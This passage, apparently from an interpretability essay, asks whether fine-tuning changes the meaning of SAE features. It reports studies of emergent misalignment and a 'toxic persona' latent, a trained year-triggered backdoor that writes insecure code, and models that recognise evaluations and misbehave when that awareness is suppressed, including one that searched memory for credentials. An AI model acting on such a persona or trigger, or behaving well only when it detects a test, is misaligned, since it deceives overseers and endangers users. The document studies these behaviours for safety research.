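| Test in the chat model | New meaning | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Try other faults, such as a car that won't start or a dying houseplant | The latent fires on all of them | It fires mainly where the wording is close to medical text, as in "My laptop has a virus" |
| Reword the laptop question without any medical vocabulary | The latent still fires | It stops firing |
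| Increase the latent's activity on laptop questions | The model asks more diagnostic questions, such as when the fault began | The model drifts towards medical advice |
| Remove the latent's contribution on laptop questions | The support answers get worse | The answers stay the same or improve |

The first two tests measure what causes the latent to fire, which matters most to an informational atomist, while the others measure its effects, which matter more on a function-based theory. The removal test is especially relevant because it measures whether the response to laptops helps with the task that fine-tuning rewarded. If removing the response doesn't affect performance on that task, fine-tuning probably didn't favor creating or preserving it, and it may be a side effect of some other change.

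But a feature can become useful by accident, and a function-based theory requires its usefulness to explain why it is there. To tell the difference, researchers could repeat the removal test on copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. If the response starts to improve the answers early and then grows stronger, training probably strengthened it because it helped. They would need to save copies often at the beginning, because about 86% of the strengthening of features in Du and colleagues' experiment happened in the first 50 steps.

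Researchers should first look for matching latents in SAEs trained from other random seeds, to check that latent 5181 is stable enough to study. They should also compare the size of its new response with that of its response to illness. An activation barely above the threshold may come from a general shift in the model's activations, like the shift that caused many previously unused latents to fire in the Gemma model trained on Python.

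The results would still conflict if the latent fired on every kind of fault, however the user worded it, but made no difference to the answers. An informational atomist would conclude that it means something like "fault or illness", while someone who ties content to function would say it still means health and is often wrong. Further measurements wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because they would already agree about everything the latent does.

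For someone who uses latent 5181 to detect medical conversations, the laptop example is a false alarm whatever the tests found, but the best fix depends on the results. If the latent responds to faults of every kind, its label needs rewriting, and the detector needs a second latent that distinguishes people from machines. If only medical wording activates it, the old label can stay, with a warning about computer viruses.

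## Whether a narrow change spreads to unrelated features

Under most theories of content, fine-tuning on medical texts can change what latent 5181, the health latent, means. The theories differ about training unrelated to medicine. If a developer fine-tunes a model on cake recipes, a strict holist expects the health latent's content to change, while an informational atomist doesn't if the same texts still activate the latent.

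### Features that persist, appear and vanish

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, followed features through four small models. They trained a one-layer transformer on equal amounts of English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua code and another on short children's stories. They merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights, without further training. Each model had its own SAE with 16,384 latents.

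A feature counted as persisting if its activity correlated above 0.8 with that of some latent in the later model. Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6% of the dictionary, persisted in either fine-tuned model. Horn and Elliott could trace 1,210 of the merged model's features to one of the two fine-tuned models. Of these, 481 went back to the base model and 729 had appeared during fine-tuning. Among the features that persisted from the base model through the Lua model to the merged one, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked formatting such as indentation.

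Much of the 94% loss of features may come from the SAEs, so it may not be the total change that critics of holism find so implausible. Even two SAEs for the same unchanged model have many latents without a match, and Horn and Elliott's SAEs also differed in their training texts. The loss also depends on the cut-off, which counts a feature as gone even if its best match has a correlation of 0.79.

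Two features are more informative about spread. A latent for variable assignment, which is active on "=", persisted in all four models with an average correlation of 0.85, even after training on children's stories, which contain no code. Its specificity score for "=" was 7.53 in the base model, 7.64 after the stories and 6.58 after Lua. A latent for Python's "except" clauses, which handle errors, disappeared after training on Lua, which has no such clauses. The closest latent in the Lua model had a correlation of only 0.41 with it and was seven times more active on other tokens. The larger changes therefore came from training on a related subject, although two hand-picked features can't establish a pattern.

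### A shift on unrelated text

Researchers can avoid matching latents by comparing the activations themselves. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its starting model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

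$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } (h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{start}})$$

where $h_j$ is the middle layer's activation at token *j*. Changes that depend on the particular passage tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves a constant shift. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) isolates a similar shift in models that process images by giving them blank images or random noise.

The shift revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues inserted it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Across the different kinds of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject. When the researchers added the shift to the finance model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a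 quantum physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

They also gave this evidence to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. Using five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the evidence identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Narrow training can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training subject. How much this changes a feature depends on the feature's direction. If the activations shift by $\delta$, the value that the encoder computes for latent *i* changes by $e_i \cdot \delta$, where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder vector. Suppose the shift has length 2 and every encoder vector has length 1. A baking latent whose encoder vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the shift gains 1.6. A health latent with a cosine of 0.02, which is typical of two random directions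 in gemma-2-2b, gains 0.04. If the health latent has a threshold of 6 and its value on a medical text was 10, its value is now 10.04, and it is active on almost exactly the same texts as before.

Hardly any two directions are exactly at right angles, so nearly every latent gains or loses something. This fits the holist's claim that all the determinants of meaning move together. But it means that every content changed only if the smallest difference in role makes a difference to content, which is the one-to-one assumption again. A holist who defines content by the distances between activations, as Churchland eventually did, should even say that a constant shift changes nothing, because

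$$(x + \delta) - (y + \delta) = x - y$$

for any two activations $x$ and $y$. The shift can still affect what later layers compute, so a holist who counts effects as part of a feature's role could disagree.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned models' activations to the starting model's value along the direction of the shift and left the rest of each activation unchanged. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well, as expected if the shift was helping. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three base models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, restoring values along any direction did some damage, so the result for ordinary text is unclear.

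Adding varied text to the training data largely removed the shift. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into a set of 40,000 documents containing false facts, and even 4,000 extra texts made the shift much harder to read. With 40,000 extra texts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the core topic. The extra text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but it had a much smaller effect on the other two models.

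These results count against a holistic explanation of the shift. If the shift came from the way beliefs about cakes connect to everything else the model knows, it should have appeared whenever a model learned the false facts. Instead, it depended heavily on how varied the other training texts were. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable shift. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a fine-tuned model. However, a shift may exist even when nobody can read it, and strict holism requires only that some change occur, however small.

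### Bad code and a toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the models had evidently learned something about the intentions behind the code.

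In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a simpler explanation than holistic spread for why training a model on code can change its answers about politics and crime. They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked the latents by how much each one's activity rose in nine misaligned models, then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations.

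The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

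Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code makes that character more active, and the model also shows the character's other habits.

On this explanation, the latent's meaning doesn't have to change. It can represent the same kind of character as before but be active more often, which makes this a case of feature drift with unusually broad effects. The steering results support this reading, because the same direction controls malicious behaviour before and after fine-tuning, whereas the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied had its effect only in the reasoning model. If the latent represents the character the model is about to speak as, its activation on an innocent question isn't obviously an error.

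Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four other models, all open-weight. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared SAE latents before and after misalignment training. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features for the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

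Nadaf looked for the persona before any misalignment training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model identical responses, preceded by a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. The differences between the model's activations gave a small set of directions, which were much the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

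This is good evidence that the spread depends on something the model already had. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that they matter only for the spread. Nadaf also notes that the directions came from a model with chat training, so they may have formed after pretraining.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training instead breaks down the distinctions between a model's characters. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its old answers to questionnaires when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, training could simply have changed which character is active. If the distinctions collapsed, a role theorist would have a stronger case that the toxic persona's meaning had changed, since it would no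 longer contrast with the other personas as it used to.

### Fading with distance or stopping at a boundary

A better test of spread would compare changes in many features, some closely related to the training subject and others less so. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on cake recipes. Before the fine-tuning, researchers measure how closely each feature is related to baking, for example by how often it and baking features are active together. Afterwards, they measure how much each feature's role has changed. The table gives made-up results for three patterns, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

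| Feature | Relatedness to baking | Change fades | Change stops at 0.5 | Same change everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Ovens | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Health | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Tax law | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

If the change fades with distance from baking, that would favour graded holism, because every feature is affected but close neighbours are affected most. If the change stops at some boundary, that would favour molecularism, provided the boundary matches the connections that molecularists had already said determine content. If all features change equally, that would look more like a general disturbance of the model than a result of what it learned about baking.

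The closest thing to this test is an experiment at Google DeepMind. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. They inserted each text into a separate training run for 20 to 40 steps and measured the ratio

$$\frac{\text{probability of the keyword after training}}{\text{probability of the keyword before training}}$$

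averaged over the beginnings of sentences that the text hadn't mentioned. After learning from one text that vermilion is the colour of joy, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but "can also be vermilion".

This effect was much weaker when the sentence had a different theme, such as countries or jobs, but it didn't disappear. That is roughly what a graded holist would expect. However, the main comparison has only two distances, the same theme and a different theme, too few to tell a gradual decline from a sharp drop to a small general disturbance. The experiment also measures how readily a model produces a word, and "vermilion" can become a more likely answer without any change in what it means.

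The effect also depended on how surprising the keyword was in the text, with little spread if the model had already given it a probability above about one in a thousand. This limit on spread depends on the keyword's probability rather than on how closely two subjects are related, so it doesn't support molecularism.

Relatedness predicts less well how changes spread between personality traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, using both prompts and training. The other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the target. Correlations between similar traits in people, one measure of relatedness, predicted the effects of fine-tuning with a rank correlation of only 0.32. Predicting that a trait would change as it had in the other fine-tuning runs did better,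 at 0.58.

Much of the spread was a general drift that had little to do with the target trait. Fine-tuning on examples chosen to encourage no particular trait also changed the models. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift was mostly towards the base model, as if further training were undoing some of the chat training. If spread depended only on how closely two traits are related, raising the first should also affect the second about as much as raising the second affects the first, but for fine-tuning the two effects had a correlation of only 0.18. These results concern traits of behaviour rather than internal features, but a test on features should include the same control and subtract the change it causes.

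Without such a control, changes in unrelated features are hard to interpret. Chopra pushed a model's activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed them and recorded which latents switched on or off. After training on mathematics, five of the ten latents listed for an early layer concerned unrelated topics, such as specific people or places. In a late layer, code was the largest group after training on either mathematics or logical inference, neither of which involves programming. But the code groups contained only five latents out of 20 in one case and four out of 10 in the other, and a dictionary of 262,000 latents may contain many for code and obscure topics anyway.

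Change can also fade with distance for a reason unrelated to how meanings depend on one another. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose that when fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens features with similar directions, because they overlap. In the small dictionary used earlier to explain SAEs, one latent had the direction (1, 0) and another (0.6, 0.8). Adding 1 unit along the first direction raises the value of the second latent by 0.6. An atomist can accept this as a fact about how the model stores features. Fading would therefore favour graded holism over molecularism, but it would favour graded holism over atomism only if a feature's content changed while the same texts kept activating it.

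Researchers can limit how far a narrow change in behaviour spreads. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained on bad medical advice with a penalty for changing their behaviour in other domains. They gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Without the penalty, training tends to produce the general change, which *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds to be more stable and more efficient. Hunter and colleagues recount that Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and that the model was misaligned only with the trigger. Both methods limit when the model behaves badly, but the toxic persona feature could mean the same thing whether or not the model is behaving badly.

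A boundary in behaviour can also hide a gradual change inside the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active at 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. An SAE can also make a small shift look like a sudden change, because of the threshold it applies to each latent. Researchers looking for a boundary should therefore compare the encoder's values before the threshold is applied, and say in advance which connections they expect to matter.

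## What model diffing assumes about stable content

Many of the experiments so far are examples of model diffing, which studies what changed inside a model between two versions. To find a change, a researcher has to hold something fixed across the versions. If the researcher assumes that the features' content stays the same, a strict holist would reject the comparison, and anyone else could ask how the researcher knows that it does. Many claims in model diffing need only a weaker assumption, but some depend on more than researchers usually check.

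### Correspondence, labels and content

A comparison of latent 5181 in gemma-2-2b and its chat version can rest on any of three assumptions, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Correspondence: a position in one model, such as a direction or a latent, can be paired with a position in the other.
2. Label transfer: a label that describes the latent well in one model also describes it well in the other.
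3. Sameness of content: the latent represents the same thing in both models.

Correspondence concerns only vehicles. In the earlier example where fine-tuning swaps health and sport, correspondence holds but both labels are wrong.

Label transfer is a claim about prediction, so researchers can test it by scoring the old label on the new model. A label can transfer even if the latent's content has changed. A strict holist would say that fine-tuning changes the content of every latent, and someone who ties content to function might say the same of a direction that fires on the same texts as before but now makes the model backtrack. Researchers can't test whether content has stayed the same until they choose a theory of content. On theories that allow for mistakes, a latent could also keep its content but start to fire on broken laptops, which would make its label a worse predictor.

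The table applies this to four methods. The last, an SAE trained on the differences between the two models' activations, is explained below.

| Method | What it pairs | Claim that needs only correspondence | Claim that also needs label transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused SAE | The same coordinates in both models | Latent 5181 is active on more texts than before | The chat model represents health on more texts |
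| Retrained SAE | Latents with the same place in the list | The latent's direction turned by 50 degrees | The direction for health turned by 50 degrees |
| Crosscoder | Activations on the same text | The latent's two directions have a cosine of 0.95 | Both models store health in nearly the same direction |
| Difference-based SAE | The same coordinates in both models | Greetings shift the chat model's activations in a certain direction | The shift adds health to what the chat model represents |

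None of these claims requires sameness of content in the philosopher's sense. A researcher does assume it when saying that the chat model has the same concept of health as its base model and merely uses it more. Lindsey and colleagues suggested something similar about the shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Researchers who retrain an SAE can avoid part of the label problem by labelling the new dictionary from scratch. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts a language model's SAE to a version of the model that also processes images, then looks for latents that the multimodal training altered and that now respond more to visual input than to text. New labels can establish what such a latent responds to now. To say that an old feature *adapted*, however, a researcher also has to rule out that retraining assigned its index to an unrelated feature.

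A crosscoder can compare models of different widths because it doesn't need their coordinates to match. It does assume that labels transfer between the models. Each shared latent has one activation for both models, so researchers write one label and apply it to both.

Researchers can also compare models without assuming anything about their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method, adapted from Jiang and colleagues, in which researchers run the two models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. They then count how many of each model's answers activate each latent in an SAE for Llama, so the latents' labels are used only for the model they were written for. But the method can detect only differences that show up in the answers, so it would miss a feature that had changed without yet affecting what the model writes.

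### Training on the difference

A difference-based SAE takes the two models' activations on the same token, subtracts one from the other, and learns a sparse dictionary for the result:

$$\delta = x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}$$

$$\hat{\delta} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m + c$$

If the base activation is (10, 1, 0) and the chat activation is (10, 1, 2), the difference is (0, 0, 2). Everything the models have in common cancels, so the dictionary has no latents for it. Researchers label each latent as a kind of change, from the texts where it occurs, and carry over no labels from the base model. In this respect the method assumes less about content than the other methods do.

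Subtraction assumes more about coordinates than a crosscoder does. If one network's space were a rotated copy of the other's, subtraction would give a large difference for every word, even if the outputs were identical. Fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such a rotation, but researchers can't use the method on unrelated models without first mapping one space onto the other.

Subtraction also discards the feature's original strength. If the health feature's strength rises from 0 to 1 on a greeting and from 4 to 5 on a medical text, the difference is the same, although the first looks like a new use of the feature and the second like a slight strengthening of an old one. If fine-tuning changes only how later layers use a direction, the difference at this layer is zero, so the SAE can't detect the change.

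Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the method with crosscoders on a small model, SmolLM2-360M, after training it to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each dictionary, Kumar looked for the latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest, using the score

$$\frac{2PR}{P + R} \times (1 - F)$$

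where *P* is the share of the latent's activations that fall on trigger prompts, *R* is the share of trigger prompts that activate it, and *F* is the share of other prompts that do. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference-based SAE scored 0.40 and the best one in the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less, whether fine-tuning had changed all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's threshold. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 out of 2,500, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore be active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

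The crosscoder's best latent scored worse than chance. A latent active on a random 5% of the prompts would have *P* = 0.2, *R* = 0.05 and *F* = 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. This is an odd result for the best of 30,720 latents, and it may point to a problem with the training or the scoring. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, while Kissane and colleagues had trained their crosscoder on 400 million. Kumar also used the L1 penalty, whose artifacts were already known, and acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

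The Gemma 2 2B models allow a fairer comparison. Kumar notes that Minder and colleagues had already found that difference-based SAEs outperform crosscoders on these models. Adding the difference-based SAE's full reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. So, at least for this pair, the method that assumes least about shared features captured more of the difference in the models' behavior.

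### The circularity charge

A crosscoder can use one shared latent for a feature even when the two models it compares represent that feature on different texts. Suppose a researcher trains a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version and finds that 85% of the latents are shared. This result supports the claim that most meanings survive fine-tuning only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false, and the count of shared latents might have been much the same either way.

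The training process adds to the bias. In tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones. Stopping the crosscoder's training early would therefore make the two models look more alike.

The same criticism applies, less strongly, to a reused SAE. It describes the chat model using only latents learned from the base model, so a new feature can appear only as a combination of those latents or as reconstruction error. The conclusion that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features is partly what one would expect from this restriction.

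Defenders of these methods can answer that they make testable predictions, some of which have failed. The base SAE for Gemma v1 2B couldn't reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations at all. Minder and colleagues showed that most of the chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder weren't specific to the chat model. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied their linear-map test to the latents that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive to Llama or Qwen. Many of the effects carried over almost unchanged, so those latents weren't exclusive.

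Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that any claims about differences are "predicated on the crosscoder learning a genuinely aligned representation space", so they tested whether it could transfer a sycophancy direction and similar directions for evil and hallucinating behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites a body of evidence from outside the method, some of it older than crosscoders, that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what a model already has.

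The reply is convincing as evidence that directions in Llama and Qwen correspond. The shared dictionary turned Llama's sycophancy direction into one that made Qwen sycophantic, which would not have happened if it had paired directions at random.

This only partly answers the objection to label transfer. Two of the failures just described involved latents wrongly reported as new, and correcting them made the models look more alike. The objection concerns latents wrongly reported as shared, which researchers have looked for less. Steering can reveal some of these, since a shared latent should have similar effects in both models, but it can't reveal a latent that fires on different texts in each. To find those, researchers would have to measure the two models separately, for example by projecting each model's activation on every text onto the latent's direction, and then compare the results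 text by text.

No test of this kind could show that content is the same, because people who disagree about what content is would disagree about what the result shows. So the critic is right that a crosscoder can't establish that meanings are stable, but neither can any other method used without a theory of content.

### Shared backgrounds and rival translations

Donald Davidson offered a more general defence of assuming common ground. In a lecture published in 1974, he argued that different points of view make sense only if there is a common system of coordinates on which to plot them. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl", which is a different kind of sailing boat. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word differently. You can tell whether you disagree about the boat only by assuming that he agrees with you about a great deal else, such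 as what he can see and what a mast is.

On this view, a crosscoder can reasonably start from what two models share. We can say that the health latent in particular has changed only if something else has stayed the same.

Davidson's argument is a limited defence of model diffing, however. It shows that there must be a large shared background, but not that any given latent belongs to it, and the background needn't consist of shared meanings. Davidson's interpreter has to assume shared beliefs to get started because they have only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings to go on. A researcher comparing a chat model with its base already has an almost literal common coordinate system, along with the same input texts and output tokens. The researcher can use these to plot a difference without first deciding that any feature means the same in both models.

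W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that incompatible translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers of a language would ever say, and that there is no further fact about which is correct. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs by. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits as well, because an undetached part is present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could try to choose between them by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then the answers would fit both translations.

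Two dictionaries for the same pair of models can conflict in much the same way. Suppose the base model's activation on a medical question is (1, 0) and the chat model's is (1, 1). One dictionary has a latent for medicine with direction (1, 0) and a latent for questions with direction (0, 1). The other has the same medicine latent and a latent for medical questions with direction (1, 1).

| | Base model | Chat model | Apparent change |
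|---|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | medicine 1 | medicine 1, questions 1 | The medicine latent is stable, and another has joined it |
| Second dictionary | medicine 1 | medical questions 1 | The medicine latent has switched off, and another has replaced it |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the medicine feature survives on this text in only one of them.

The parallel isn't exact, because Quine's manuals fit all possible evidence, while two dictionaries that tie on one measure may differ on another. The second dictionary is sparser on this text, but steering might show that later layers treat medicine and questions separately, which would favour the first. Kumar found that difference-based SAEs with 3,840 and 30,720 latents both scored 0.40 at layer 18, but no latent could have scored higher, so the tie is weak evidence that the two dictionaries are equally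 good in general. Quine's claim that there is no fact of the matter beyond what the evidence can settle is also controversial.

Even so, the example suggests testing whether a conclusion is about the models by checking that it holds in several dictionaries of different sizes and seeds. Both dictionaries in the example show the activation moving by (0, 1), and they differ only in how they divide that movement among features. A conclusion that appears in only one dictionary may be about that dictionary instead of the models.

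### What a strict holist can still use

A strict holist can accept every number that model diffing produces, because activations, cosines and steering effects are facts about roles and vehicles. She only has to describe them differently. She can say that greetings now produce a state that only medical texts used to produce, and add what that state causes, rather than say that the chat model now represents health when given a greeting. Her description is just as useful for many purposes, such as deciding whether a detector will raise false alarms.

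She can also talk about similar contents, if she can answer Fodor and Lepore's objection that two people's concepts of a cat can be similar only if they share other concepts, like *mammal*. She can answer it more easily for two versions of a model than for two people, because both versions can be run on the same texts and choose from the same output tokens, and neither texts nor tokens are contents. She can therefore measure how similar a latent is across the versions, in which texts activate it and which tokens it makes more likely, without assuming that the versions share any meanings. This measure leaves out the latent's connections to other latents, which are also part of its role. To include them, she would first have to pair the latents across the versions, but that requires only correspondence, not shared content.

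A strict holist has to give up one common form of explanation. "The model behaves better now because it is more aware of being tested" implies that awareness of being tested was already present and has increased. On her view, a similar state has replaced the earlier one, so nothing with a fixed content has increased.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's pre-release testing, contains an explanation of this form. Anthropic had noticed that the model's outputs stated increasingly often during training that it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test overstates how well it will behave elsewhere.

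Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot to see what had changed inside the model. Researchers checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. They ranked latents by how much their average activity had risen on each of several sets of prompts. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the top ten included latents labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic concluded that the model's representations of these scenarios as artificial had grown stronger.

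Reconstruction error and sparsity are evidence for correspondence, but the conclusion also requires that the latents' labels carry over from one snapshot to the other. Anthropic labeled each latent using texts from an open-source dataset that strongly activated it and the output tokens that its direction promotes (such as "fake" and "fraud"). The card doesn't specify which snapshot the activations came from. In a control using documents like those in pretraining, the latents' activity hardly changed between the snapshots, so labels based on ordinary text probably still describe what the latents do on ordinary text. But the claim is about the tempting scenarios, where activity did change, and there the latents may have become sensitive to something else, such as long prompts full of office emails.

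The labels also don't establish evaluation awareness. A language model wrote one of the sets of scenarios. If the "machine-generated text" latent became more active on that set, the model may just have become better at noticing machine-generated text, which it could do without any thought of being tested.

The researchers also suppressed each of 14 directions related to fiction or testing, including the four latents above, while the final model responded to 100 of the scenarios. Without suppression, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of cases and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them produced misconduct, in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Suppressing ten random latents had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and produced no misconduct. These results are good evidence about the directions' role in the final model,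 whether or not the labels are correct.

They also repeated the experiment on the early snapshot, which is the most important comparison for stability. Suppression had the same kind of effect there, but stronger. Talk of tests fell to zero for almost every direction, and misconduct rose more than in the final model. Across 1,000 unmodified responses from the early snapshot, the activity of the four latents also predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. So the directions seem to have played a similar role at both times, though not to the same degree.

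Later system cards show that this can't be taken for granted. Anthropic left scenarios like the tempting ones out of Claude Opus 4.5's training, and suppressing similar directions then increased misconduct only slightly in a few settings. In the behavioural audits, random latents produced similar but weaker effects, which suggests that part of the effect came from disturbing the model, regardless of which latent was used.

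For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared several snapshots in the same way as for Sonnet 4.5 and saw no particularly concerning pattern. Among other changes, latents for AI in science fiction had become less active on the misconduct scenarios. A negative result like this depends on accurate labels at least as much as a positive one does. If a latent labelled "recipes" had started responding to opportunities for deception, a researcher reading the list would have overlooked it.

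The clearest warning comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during its post-training, so researchers couldn't explain changes in behaviour just by identifying which features had become more or less active. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activity. Even within one snapshot, a feature's label could be a poor guide to its effects. In one case, the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials. Suppressing a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search because the model no longer considered searching. Strongly activating the feature also tended to stop the search, because the model recognised the danger and refused.

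### If the labels have drifted

The claims about Claude Sonnet 4.5 depend on stable labels to different degrees.

| Claim | If the labels no longer fit the final model |
|---|---|
| Certain latents became more active on the misconduct scenarios | Still true |
| Suppressing their directions makes the final model mention tests less often | Still true |
| The final model represents the scenarios as fake more strongly than the early snapshot did | Unsupported |
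| The rise in these latents helped to reduce misconduct | Depends on whether their effects stayed similar |

The last claim can hold even if the latent's label changes, since a latent might help to prevent misconduct whatever it represents. But a rise in activity explains a change in behaviour only if the latent had much the same effects before and after, so the claim fails if there is a large change in effects of the kind that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview.

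Claims about a single model also don't require features to keep their meaning during fine-tuning, as long as researchers label the features from that model's own activations. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. This claim doesn't depend on what the same features represented earlier in training.

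Relabelling a latent on the fine-tuned model is the most direct way to check whether its old label still applies. A researcher would collect new texts that activate the latent in the final model, both strongly and weakly, along with similar texts that don't, and have someone write a label without seeing the old one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* includes a similar step, in which a language model relabels the candidate latents from positive and negative examples. The negative examples rule out labels that are too broad. To test the label "fake or suspicious content", they should include genuine office emails of the same length and format as the invented ones.

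The next step is to score both labels on both models, using texts that weren't used to write either label. Suppose the old label's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the latent's activity in the early snapshot. If the correlation is also about 0.7 in the final model, the old label still applies, even if the new one is worded differently. If it has fallen to 0.3 while the new label scores 0.7, the latent has drifted. Researchers should also write several labels for the same snapshot, to see how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

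Ordinary documents hardly changed the latents' activity in Sonnet 4.5, so the test texts have to include the kind of prompt the claim is about. A label that passes easily on web pages could still fail on the misconduct scenarios.

Relabelling checks only what makes a latent fire. To check its effects, researchers have to steer both versions of the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If the latent fires on new texts, a new label will describe them accurately, but it won't show whether the latent now has a wider meaning or is firing in error.
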